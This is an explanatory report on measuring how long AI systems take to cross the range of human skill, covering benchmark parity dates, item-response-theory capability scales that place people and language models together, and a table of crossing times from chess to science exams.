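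These repeated runs show how much a parity date can depend on who did the testing. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55 per cent, give or take 3 points. Epoch thinks differences in test settings explain the gap, but it couldn't identify the exact cause because developers often don't publish their settings. Against a human baseline of 60 per cent, the model would have reached parity by Anthropic's figure but not by Epoch's.

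Three models scored between 13 and 15 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25, because they didn't put their answers in the required form. Someone looking for the year AI reached beginner level could mistake this formatting problem for a lack of knowledge and choose too late a date. Epoch's own tests leave out models that only their developers can use, such as Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, and this can also make parity with humans appear later than it was. Epoch's documentation lists no field for human scores, so users have to find a baseline elsewhere and check that the people took the same version of the test.

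### How much is missing?

The largest survey of such data, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), used Papers with Code while it was still running. It collected results for 3,765 benchmarks across 947 tasks in computer vision and language. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51 per cent, had results from three or more dates. The others had too few to show how performance changed.

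To compare the shapes of progress, Ott and colleagues kept only record scores and required at least five of them over at least a year. That left 654 benchmarks, about one in six. Some benchmarks had several scoring rules, so there were 1,079 curves, which software sorted into three groups by shape:

- 460 rose fairly steadily.
- 378 came close to their highest value early and then levelled off.
- 241 stayed nearly flat for a while and then jumped.

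These shapes describe progress relative to each benchmark's own results. For their maps of progress, Ott and colleagues measured the size of each new record as

r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record).

In the notebook's figures for ImageNet, the error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 2.3 per cent in 2017, an improvement of 25.9 points. AlexNet accounted for 9.3 of those points in 2012, so r is about 0.36. The formula doesn't include human performance, so a curve that levels off at human level looks the same as one that levels off far below it. Ott and colleagues thought it would be better to set the top of each scale by hand, for example from the scores of human experts, but such figures don't exist for the vast majority of benchmarks.

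The shape of a curve affects how far its parity date can be trusted. If scores rise steadily, a slightly different human baseline moves the date only slightly. If they level off near human level, a one-point difference in the baseline can move the date by years or mean that AI never reached parity. When scores jump, the parity date is usually clear, but the program may have passed beginners and experts at once, and then the database can't separate the entry date from the exit date. A long flat stretch may mean that programs stopped improving, that they reached the highest possible score, or that researchers moved on to another test.

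Many record scores never got into Papers with Code. Ott and colleagues picked 20 benchmarks at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read a random 365 of the citing papers, and 14 of those reported a new record. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 291 such papers. Papers with Code had 95, or about a third. Because this estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be from 20 to 55 per cent.

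Missing results can only make a parity date too late. A valid score above the baseline proves that AI had reached parity by then, but an unlisted program may have reached it earlier. If a database contains a random third of all records, it will miss an average of two records after parity before it includes one. With a new record every six months, the date would be about a year late. The delay is probably shorter on well-known benchmarks, because the papers missing from Papers with Code mostly had few citations. The first result can also be missing, which makes the starting date too late, so the time to parity can be too long or too short.

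### Finding a parity date in one entry

The notebook's ImageNet table shows how to find a parity date and what to check. Eckersley and Nasser listed nine results between 2010 and 2017, including these four:

| Date | Entry | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2014 | VGG | 7.4 per cent |
| 10 April 2015 | Deep Image, labelled "withdrawn" | 4.6 per cent |
| 10 December 2015 | MSRA (Microsoft) | 3.6 per cent |
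| 26 September 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0 per cent |

The table has no human score, so readers have to supply one. If they use the practised annotator's 5.1 per cent, the first result to match it is from April 2015.

The label alone rules that result out, so the date moves to December. The original paper can also show whether a date is exact. In the notebook's table for handwritten digits, many results are dated 1 July, probably because the compilers knew only the year.

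A program's result can be compared with a person's only if both did the same task. Here both could give five labels per photograph, and comparing the program with someone allowed only one would be meaningless.

The baseline comes from one practised person and a sample of images, so the true human error rate could plausibly be between 4.0 and 6.2 per cent. Microsoft's 3.6 is below that range and VGG's 7.4 is above it, so the uncertainty doesn't change which of the two reached human level. The withdrawn 4.6 would have fallen inside the range. If the untrained volunteers were the baseline, AlexNet would have reached parity in October 2012.

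The table could easily be missing networks that first appeared between contests, because nearly all its results come from an annual contest. Apart from the withdrawn result, it has nothing for the sixteen months between VGG and Microsoft's network. A straight line between those two results would put parity in early June 2015, but no program in the table reached it then, so a range of dates is better than a single one. An unlisted network could have reached parity even before August 2014, but it would have needed an error rate more than two points below VGG's.

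The resulting entry would read "parity with one practised annotator, five labels per image, probably between August 2014 and December 2015". That range excludes the AI Index's date of 2016 and is consistent with the 2015 exit date that AI Impacts chose. To calculate a crossing time, someone still has to find out when programs first matched a beginner.

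## Can language models and people be placed on one scale across many tests?

The main limit of the databases is that most record only one human score per benchmark. A common scale for all benchmarks would solve this problem, because crowd workers who took one test and scientists who took another could both serve as thresholds. The crossing time would be the interval between the dates when AI reached each threshold. Researchers have built such a scale for language models, and it works fairly well. The first attempt to add people to it gave 29 months from the average human to the domain expert, but that figure depends on very few human scores and on leaving out tests that people find easy.

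### One number per model

A single benchmark can compare models only over a narrow range of ability, because models below that range all score near zero and models above it all score near 100 per cent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one wider scale. The idea comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

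Each model m gets a capability, C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. An S-shaped curve turns these into the expected score:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The Elo formula has the same form, with a human or computer opponent in place of the benchmark.

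A small invented example shows how two benchmarks can be joined. Suppose both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88 per cent on it, so its capability is

0 + ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.

Model A also takes the hard benchmark and gets 27 per cent. The difficulty of that benchmark is therefore

2 − ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ 3.

Model B has taken only the hard benchmark, where it scored 50 per cent, so its capability is 3. The formula predicts that it would score σ(3), or about 95 per cent, on the easy benchmark. This prediction depends entirely on Model A, the only model that has taken both benchmarks.

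Real scores are noisy and the slopes are also unknown, so the method needs many models scored on several of the same tests. After dropping models with three scores or fewer, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about 19 per cent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for large values.

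The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, Claude 2 has a capability of 1.40, GPT-4 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65.

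One number per model predicts benchmark scores well, accounting on average for 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* attributes this to the high correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks. There are exceptions even among models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

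### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI, where Ho and Denain work, publishes a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By late 2026 it included scores for 264 models. Epoch AI now rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and corrects for questions known to be faulty. It excludes models released before 2023 because too few benchmarks cover them.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the fitting also now estimates a range of plausible capabilities for each model instead of a single best value. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score of 150 means nothing by itself, and Epoch AI warns that old scores can shift slightly whenever it adds new results.

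The slopes show how an error in a score turns into an error in capability. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Now suppose that a group of people whose true score is 50 per cent happens to get 60. Its capability comes out too high by

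ln(0.6 / 0.4) / 0.08 ≈ 5 points

if the test was WeirdML, but only about 2 if it was ARC-AGI. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the same ten-point mistake would move a crossing date by about four months on one test and less than two on the other.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that this OpenAI model scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. Each field's score takes its benchmark difficulties from the general index. Epoch AI says in *Domain-specific ECI* that these scores can't be used to follow long-term progress within a field, so they can't be used to date when AI crossed the human range there.

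The index contains no people, so it can't say when a model reached human level. Someone has to add human scores first.

### Groups of people, fitted as if they were models

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed people and language models on one scale using the original Rosetta Stone data (*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*). The group collected published human scores, sorted them into tiers, and entered each tier in the table as though it were another model. The same fitting procedure then gave each tier a capability score.

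The lab defined an average human as a crowd worker or other non-specialist, and a skilled generalist as someone with advanced education in a different field. A domain expert has a doctorate in the subject or works in it professionally. Top performers include leading mathematicians and the best test-takers. The lab also made separate tiers for committees, meaning teams or pooled answers.

| Tier | Human scores used, per cent | Capability | Date on the trend line |
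|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | MMLU 34.5; ScienceQA 88.4 | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | GPQA Diamond 21.9; GSM8K 96.8; MATH Level 5 40; OSWorld 72.4 | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | GPQA Diamond 81.2 and 69.7; MMLU 89.8 | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | FrontierMath 35; PRBench Finance 79.6 | 2.97 | None given |
| Top performer | GeoBench 90; MATH Level 5 90 | 4.53 | October 2027, projected |

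MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and ScienceQA covers school science. GSM8K contains school math word problems, MATH Level 5 contains hard competition math problems, and FrontierMath goes up to research mathematics. PRBench Finance contains professional finance tasks.

To find the dates, the lab drew a straight line through the capabilities of the three best models at each point in time and noted when the line passed each tier. It passed the average human in December 2022 and the domain expert 29 months later, in May 2025. By the calendar-year rule, the crossing took three years.

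The line rises by about 0.82 units a year. The domain expert is 1.99 units above the average human, and the top performer is 1.99 units above the domain expert, so the line takes 29 months to cross each gap. It reaches the top performer in October 2027, 58 months after passing the average human. The lab gave a range of May 2027 to March 2028 for that date, but the range allows only for uncertainty in the trend and treats the top performer's score of 4.53 as exact.

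Even 58 months would not be directly comparable with the 49 years for chess. The chess figure starts from a beginner who knows little more than the rules, while the 58 months starts from an average adult, who has had years of schooling in much of what these tests cover. Starting from a child who has just learned to read would make the crossing longer, but nobody has measured where such a child would fall on the scale.

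### How much the dates depend on a few scores

Most tiers depend on two to four scores. The lab's list has a third score for average humans, on the quiz TriviaQA, but the lab also includes TriviaQA among the benchmarks it removed, which leaves two.

The top-performer tier is essentially two people. One is the best player of GeoBench, and the other won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and took the MATH test. Neither tried the other's test. So the level that a general model is projected to reach in 2027 combines one person's knowledge of places with another's skill at competition mathematics. The skilled generalist's result on MATH Level 5 also comes from one person, a doctoral student in computer science.

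Some of the figures aren't test scores. The 89.8 per cent for experts on MMLU is an estimate by the test's makers, and the 79.6 per cent for a committee on PRBench Finance is how often experts agreed with one another. The committee's other result is 35 per cent on FrontierMath. Ho and colleagues thought the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them. If it overestimates FrontierMath's difficulty, it also overestimates the committee's ability.

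Two groups of experts took the science test GPQA Diamond, and their results differ enough to move a date noticeably. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, scores of 81.2 and 69.7 per cent correspond to capabilities

ln(0.812 / 0.188) − ln(0.697 / 0.303) ≈ 0.63 units

apart. At 0.82 units a year, that is about nine months. With a slope of 2 it would be between four and five. So someone with only one of the two groups would get a different crossing time from someone with only the other, though both groups had doctorates or were working towards them.

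The trend line adds some uncertainty because it can pass a tier months before or after an actual model does. The skilled generalist tier is just below Claude 3 Opus, whose release on 29 February 2024 fits the lab's date. But Epoch AI's index puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126.2 points and Claude 3 Opus at 126.5, with intervals several points wide. Dating the tier by the first model to reach it could therefore put it eleven months earlier. The domain expert tier is level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, first released in March 2025. On those dates, AI would have taken 24 months to get from skilled generalist to domain expert, compared with 15 on the trend line.

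The December 2022 date for the average human is the hardest to check, because Epoch AI's current index doesn't go back that far.

A reader of the lab's post objected more broadly that average humans, skilled generalists and experts are all still employable. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and done worse than the leading models. Both are right, because the tiers describe performance on short questions with checkable answers. The lab warned against reading them as levels of professional competence.

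Epoch AI has measured the difference on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested their successors, which had the two highest scores on the capabilities index. Neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although models had passed the domain-expert tier on the lab's scale about eighteen months earlier.

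### When average people outrank experts

Before fitting the tiers, the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. These are mostly puzzles and common-sense questions, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI. With all 38 benchmarks, the average human's estimated capability was higher than that of both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

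This happened because the method measures difficulty by how models perform. If models fail a test, it counts as hard, and anyone who passes it counts as highly capable. On VPCT, a test of visual physics, three volunteers got everything right. Researchers mostly give such tests to ordinary people and give the difficult science questions to specialists. The average human was therefore credited with excellent results on "hard" puzzles, while the skilled generalist scored 21.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing.

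Missing data is part of the problem. The lab filled some of the gaps by assuming that experts would score 100 per cent wherever average people scored above 90. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human still came out too high, probably because nobody had given ordinary people the hardest tests. More human results would help, and the lab called for them.

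But better data would solve only part of the problem, because no single order of difficulty fits both people and models. People who can answer doctoral chemistry questions can nearly always also say what happens when a ball rolls off a table. Models have often answered the chemistry questions correctly but got the one about the ball wrong. A scale that ranks the tests correctly for one group therefore has to misplace the other.

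Removing the eight benchmarks puts the tiers in a sensible order, and the lab presented its results as applying only to technical and scientific tests. But AI was weakest compared with ordinary people on the removed benchmarks, so leaving them out probably makes AI appear to pass the average human earlier. An estimate of when AI passed the average human in general ability would need to include them.

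### Four skills instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a revision that restores the eight benchmarks and gives each model and each group of people four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, which determine how much each ability counts towards its score. In the usual notation for models of this kind, the expected score is

g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

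where the θs are the test-taker's abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights, d is its difficulty and g is the score from guessing. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The lab tried a version that required all the relevant skills at once, but the calculation never settled on an answer.

The lab named the four skills after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

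- Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and its successor.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning covers GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of chemistry and biology.
- Agentic capabilities are those a model needs for long tasks, such as freelance projects and software repairs.
- "Legacy QA" covers older question-and-answer tests.

The last of these can't be used to date when AI crossed the range of human skill. Testers last ran its main benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the human lead it reports is only over those older models.

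When the lab left out individual scores and predicted them from the rest, its predictions were far more accurate with four skills than with a single scale. This is good evidence that the problem with the single scale was not just due to chance in a few human results.

However, the revision's table of test-takers and benchmarks is even sparser than the original Rosetta Stone data, with scores in only 6 per cent of its cells compared with 19 per cent. The average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation gave different sets of abilities.

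The lab therefore added two assumptions. It nudged the estimates so that each new model in a product line would score higher than the one before, and it required a domain expert to score at least as high as a skilled generalist on every skill, with similar rules for other tiers. The second assumption makes it impossible for average people to outrank experts, so their correct order in the revision is not evidence that the human scores have improved. The data still constrain how far apart the tiers are, but only weakly.

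Even with these assumptions, the ten runs did not agree. Six put the human tiers in one set of positions and four in another, and both sets fitted the scores equally well. The disagreement hardly affects scientific knowledge, but it changes the result for the other two skills:

| Skill | Best models at the end of August 2026, six runs | The other four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human tier | Much the same |
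| Agentic capabilities | About level with skilled generalists; projected to pass a committee of experts by mid-2027 | About to pass every tier |
| Fluid intelligence | Probably above average people, below experts; projected to pass experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 | Still below average people |

The projections assume that progress continues in a straight line at its recent rate. Some of the 95 per cent ranges for the six runs that agree extend to 2035, and the ranges for the other four are mostly wider.

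The clearest result is that models have passed experts on scientific knowledge, but it also needs the most careful interpretation. It is well supported for late 2026, when the best model scored 94.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond and the better group of experts scored 81.2. Models were also far ahead of experts on tests of biology (87.5 to 60.5 per cent) and chemistry (80.9 to 43.3). But the lab's estimates place every model since 2023 above all the human tiers, which would put the crossing more than a year before the single scale's date of May 2025. That is hard to believe for GPQA itself, because as late as October 2024 both of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conflicting scores, 65 and 55 per cent, were below those of either group of experts.

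The chemistry test may explain the contradiction. Experts did badly on it, perhaps because it covers many specialised areas and each expert knows only a few. A model that remembers a little of everything can outscore them long before it can answer hard questions in their own subject. The lab thought the result reflected breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

The lab also moved some people between tiers without changing their scores, which changed the levels that AI has to pass. It reclassified the olympiad medallist, one of the two top performers in the first version, as a domain expert. It also reassigned the MMLU estimate of 89.8 per cent from domain experts to the best high-school students.

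### Is there a single crossing date?

This evidence doesn't give a single date for when AI passes a group of people, because the year can differ by skill. For domain experts, the single scale gave May 2025. If AI has to pass them in only one of the three useful skills, the revised estimates imply 2023 or earlier. If it has to be ahead in all three, the six runs that agree imply no earlier than spring 2027. The gap between those two dates is about four years, longer than the 29 months AI supposedly took to get from average human to expert.

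The length of the crossing also depends on the rule. Someone who requires AI to lead in all three skills must use the same rule for the entry date. Going by the six runs, AI had probably passed average people at all three by August 2026, but going by the other four, it had not. With the domain-expert projection of 2027, the crossing could take a year or less. It would look very fast only because both dates depend on the slowest skill, even though AI had passed experts at another skill long before.

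A usable entry in a table of crossing times would therefore name the skill, the tests and both groups of people. "Average human to domain expert, technical tests, 2022 to 2025" is a defensible description of the lab's first result, but "AI crossed the human range in 29 months" is not, because it omits those details.

### Rating the questions instead

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) rates each question by what it requires instead of by how often models fail it, which avoids one weakness of the Rosetta Stone method. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, attention, understanding of other minds, and several fields of knowledge.

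Each dimension has a written description of every level from 0 to 5 and above. On most of the knowledge dimensions, level 3 corresponds to high school, level 4 to an undergraduate degree, and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. On the dimension for the amount of work involved, a level 5 task would take a competent person at least 16 hours. A language model rated the questions, and Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with people's on a sample of them.

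A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that are at least as demanding on that dimension as on any other. A model with an ability of 4 in natural science should correctly answer about half of the undergraduate-level science questions that are no more demanding on any other dimension. Adding a new model to the comparison doesn't change this score, though it could change a score on the Epoch index.

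This should also make it easier to compare models with people. A puzzle doesn't get a high rating just because AI has trouble with it, so ordinary people who solve it don't appear exceptionally able. The score can still mislead when a question needs several kinds of ability or knowledge. Suppose a model is excellent at mathematics but knows little biology, and it fails a question that needs difficult mathematics and slightly easier biology. ADeLe counts the failure against the model's mathematics score and leaves it out of the biology score.

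The lab has used ADeLe to follow 21 language models over time, and found steady gains on every dimension. To compare the models with people, it took 183 questions with public success rates from an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds. It then defined a hypothetical student, at about the top 20 per cent of the age group, who gets a question right only if at least a fifth of real students did, and always gets those questions right. Models passed this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on the seven groups of dimensions where a comparison was possible.

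That is later than December 2022, when AI passed the average adult on the lab's single scale. Both dates can be right, because a bright 13-year-old may well be better at school mathematics and science than the average adult. The dates also come from different questions and scoring methods. The imagined student is more consistent than any real one, who would sometimes fail an easy question and get a hard one right.

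ADeLe is less reliable at its upper end. The best models now score above 5 on every group of dimensions, but version 1.0, which the lab used, contains no questions rated above 5. Those scores are extrapolated from how rarely the models fail questions that are too easy for them. All the questions are text-only and models answer without tools, so the method doesn't cover long agentic tasks, where AI was furthest from a clear result on the lab's other scale. The 21 models also exclude the Claude family, which could make some dates too late.

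*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), by other researchers, uses ADeLe's ratings to predict, before a model answers a question, whether the answer is likely to be wrong. ADeLe still lacks the human data needed to measure crossing times. A follow-up project is trying to place the whole world's population on the scales, but the lab found its extrapolations too fragile to use. The lab has no group of adult experts on the scales either, so ADeLe can suggest when AI passed a good school pupil but can't yet give a date for passing experts.

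## How long does a crossing usually take, and how widely does it vary?

The median crossing time of the 17 finished cases is about 14 years, and individual cases run from one year to about fifty. The median is a poor guide to any particular task. It is about 25 years for board games and six for the other tasks. The cases also cover different parts of the human skill range, and every finished case that runs from a true beginner to the best human is a board game.

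### Seventeen finished cases

In the table, a "full" span runs from a beginner to the best human, and a "partial" span covers only part of that. Where the records allow a range of years, the last column gives its midpoint.

| Task | Stretch of skill | Span | Years | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best human | Full | 36 to 51 | 43.5 |
| Checkers | Beginner to best human | Full | 30 to 45 | 37.5 |
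| Go | Beginner to best human | Full | 18 to 49 | 33.5 |
| Shogi | Beginner to best human | Full | 8 to 43 | 25.5 |
| Backgammon | Beginner to best human | Full | 14 to 24 | 19 |
| Scrabble | Beginner to best human | Full | 0 to 21 | 10.5 |
| Othello | Beginner to best human | Full | 0 to 20 | 10 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to strong professional | Partial | 20 | 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | Partial | 20 | 20 |
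| Limit hold'em | Above average to best human | Partial | 10 to 18 | 14 |
| Text summarisation | Beginner to average | Partial | 14 | 14 |
| Visual art | Above average to superhuman | Partial | 7 | 7 |
| ImageNet | Untrained to trained person | Partial | 1 to 9 | 5 |
| Technical tests for language models | Average adult to domain expert | Partial | 3 | 3 |
| *Jeopardy!* | Lower champion level to best champions | Partial | 2 to 3 | 2.5 |
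| GPQA science questions | Well below expert to above expert | Partial | 1 | 1 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Silver-medal to gold-medal standard | Partial | 1 | 1 |

The table leaves out bridge, where AI has not finished the crossing after at least 28 years, and robotic dexterity, which has no entry date. For *Jeopardy!*, it counts only the stretch that IBM recorded, not the decade that AI Impacts inferred.

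The last two rows come from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of tests on which AI has overtaken experts. When GPQA appeared in late 2023, experts scored 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves, and the best model scored 39 per cent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7 per cent. At the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the systems ran for days. A year later, Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points under stricter conditions, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

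Estimates for ImageNet vary widely because the date when AI passed the top of the human range is disputed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) put it in 2015, based on the score of one trained annotator. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, used a stricter test, a year-long comparison of models with five trained people using new labels for 40,000 images. Only models from 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories that are objects, people were still 4 per cent more accurate than the best model, and 11 per cent more accurate on a newer set of images. If AI passed the top of the human range in 2020, the crossing took eight years counting from AlexNet, or nine counting from the program that matched the weakest volunteer in 2011.

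### How the median moves

| Cases admitted | Number | Shortest | Median | Longest | Median if all ranges are at their low or high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All finished cases | 17 | 1 | 14 | 43.5 | 8 or 20 |
| Board games | 7 | 10 | 25.5 | 43.5 | 14 or 43 |
| Full-span cases (the same seven) | 7 | 10 | 25.5 | 43.5 | 14 or 43 |
| Partial-span cases | 10 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 5 or 8 |
| Chess, checkers and Go only | 3 | 33.5 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 30 or 49 |

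The figures use midpoints, except in the last column. The shortest full-span crossing might have taken much less than ten years, because the records for Othello and Scrabble set no useful lower limit.

The board games and the full-span cases are the same seven tasks, so this table can't show why they took so long. Board games may be unusually slow to master, or AI may need decades to get from beginner to best human at any task. Limit hold'em, a card game, comes closest to testing this. If the poorly documented ORAC played at beginner level by 1984, the full crossing took at least 23 years, close to the board-game median. That is some evidence that the width of the span matters, but it comes from only one game.

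The overall median is also sensitive to single entries. Using Johnson's published figure of about ten years for retinopathy instead of twenty would lower the median from 14 years to 10.5. Removing the three most recent rows, on language-model tests and the Olympiad, would raise it to 16.5. At least one of those rows should arguably be dropped, because GPQA is also among the tests behind the language-model row.

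### How the published summaries compare

The full-span median of about 25 years supports AI Impacts' 2015 estimate of "on the order of decades", although the crossing may have taken less than two decades in two or three of the seven games. Online discussions of the same history have used the looser phrase "several years to decades", which fits more of the table but would also fit almost any result except the very shortest.

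Margondai and colleagues estimate that AI usually takes one to two years to go from well below expert level to at least the expert baseline. They left out the climb from beginner to just below expert, so this doesn't contradict the older estimate. Their figure describes recent models on exam-like questions, for which they gave most weight to results that outsiders had certified or audited. It doesn't hold for the upper part of the range in general. Programs spent twenty years close to expert level at diagnosing retinopathy, and at least a decade closing the last 300 Elo points to the top chess grandmasters.

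### Equal years can hide unequal distances

Two tasks can take the same number of years even if AI has to improve far more at one of them. On the ratings that AI Impacts used, chess programs improved by

(2,902 − 800) / 49 ≈ 43 Elo points a year.

ImageNet has no Elo ratings, but a rough conversion is possible if each picture counts as an opponent that a person either beats or loses to. The median untrained volunteer got 81 per cent right, and the better trained annotator 94.9 per cent. In Elo terms, the gap between them is

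400 × log₁₀[(0.949 / 0.051) / (0.81 / 0.19)] ≈ 256 points.

Crossing 256 points in three years works out to about 85 points a year, roughly twice the pace of chess. Most of the sixteenfold difference between the published durations therefore comes from the smaller gap, since AI would have crossed the same gap in six years at the chess pace.

The same calculation for GPQA, from the best model's 39 per cent to the experts' 65, gives about 185 points, or 280 after allowing for lucky guesses among four options. AI covered that gap in about a year, which is four to six times as fast as in chess, rather than 49 times.

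These conversions are crude. Some pictures are easy for everyone and some are too hard for anyone, which makes the gap between two people look smaller than it would on pictures of equal difficulty. Labeling a photograph correctly is also a different achievement from beating an opponent. The calculation is good enough to show that the ImageNet range is much narrower than the chess range, but not exactly how much narrower.

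The length of a crossing can also be measured in doublings of hardware. At Grace's figure of 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling, a chess program would have needed 35 to 70 doublings to cross the range through faster machines alone. If each doubling helped more on another task, the crossing would have been shorter over the same distance, even with no extra effort from researchers.

### Slow starts and fast finishes

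Average pace also doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down along the way. In chess, progress was fairly even. Ratings rose by about 28 points a year from MacHack's 1,529 in 1968 to Genius's 2,235 in 1993, then by about 51 a year to Rybka's 2,902 in 2006. These ratings come from different pools of players, so the change of pace is only approximate. Progress continued at about the same pace after programs had passed people, with the top rating rising another 656 points from 2006 to 2020, or 47 a year.

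Progress in Go was much less even. By the end of 1997 the program Handtalk had reached about 6 kyu, 24 grades above the bottom of the scale. Programs then took another 18 years to beat a professional on even terms, and at most two more to pass the best player in the world. AI Impacts noted that the top grades seem to be closer together than the lower ones. Even so, the contrast is large, and Slate Star Codex called AlphaGo "a pretty big leap" after a long period of gradual improvement. In 2015, a prediction of when Go programs would pass the champions would have been badly wrong if it was based on the long-run pace.

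On ImageNet, the jump came at the start of the crossing. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team got at least 25 per cent of the images wrong in 2010 and 2011, and would have done so again in 2012 without AlexNet. The best error rate fell by about two percentage points between the first two contests. AlexNet cut it by nearly ten, to 16.4 per cent, and passed the median untrained volunteer in that one step. At the earlier pace, the same improvement would have taken more than four years. Without AlexNet, AI would have entered the human range later, and the crossing might have looked even shorter.

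### What the number leaves out

A crossing time excludes the years before AI reached the bottom of the human range. Chess programs reached it almost immediately, but AI Impacts counted more than 14 years of work on image classification before a program matched an untrained person, and three more before one passed a trained person. In Ellis's *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, programs that summarise text took at least 47 years, from 1958 to 2005, to reach beginner level, and another 14 to reach average. Summarisation therefore took at least 61 years from the first attempt to average human skill, longer than chess took to become superhuman.

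Whether AI or human experts are ahead can also depend on the time allowed for a task. Margondai and colleagues cite 2025 results for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts with two hours per task, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. A compiler who recorded only the two-hour results would have marked RE-Bench as crossed.

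The reliability required of AI can also change the length of a crossing. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. Margondai and colleagues report that this length is about four times shorter if AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. That is two doublings, so at the seven-month doubling time they quote, the stricter standard delays the date when AI reaches a given task length by about 14 months. METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, would roughly halve the delay. A delay of this size makes little difference to a forty-year board-game crossing, but it could double the length of a one-year crossing if the stricter standard applied only to the exit.

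### Crossing times in forecasts of AI research

Forecasters want a crossing time for AI research because AI that passes the best researchers could speed up its own development. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long AI would take to go from matching the median researcher at a leading AI company to matching the best one while working much faster. They assumed that people did all the research and that the computing power used for training did not increase. Their median estimate was five years, with an 80 per cent interval of 1 to 25 years.

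Kokotajlo and Lifland based this estimate on a judgement about which obstacles might remain, not on an average of past cases, though they cited the decade of game-playing AI after AlphaGo as a reason to expect such obstacles to take years rather than decades. They expected the same stretch to take about four to seven months with AI helping, so the calendar time depends heavily on whether AI helps with the work.

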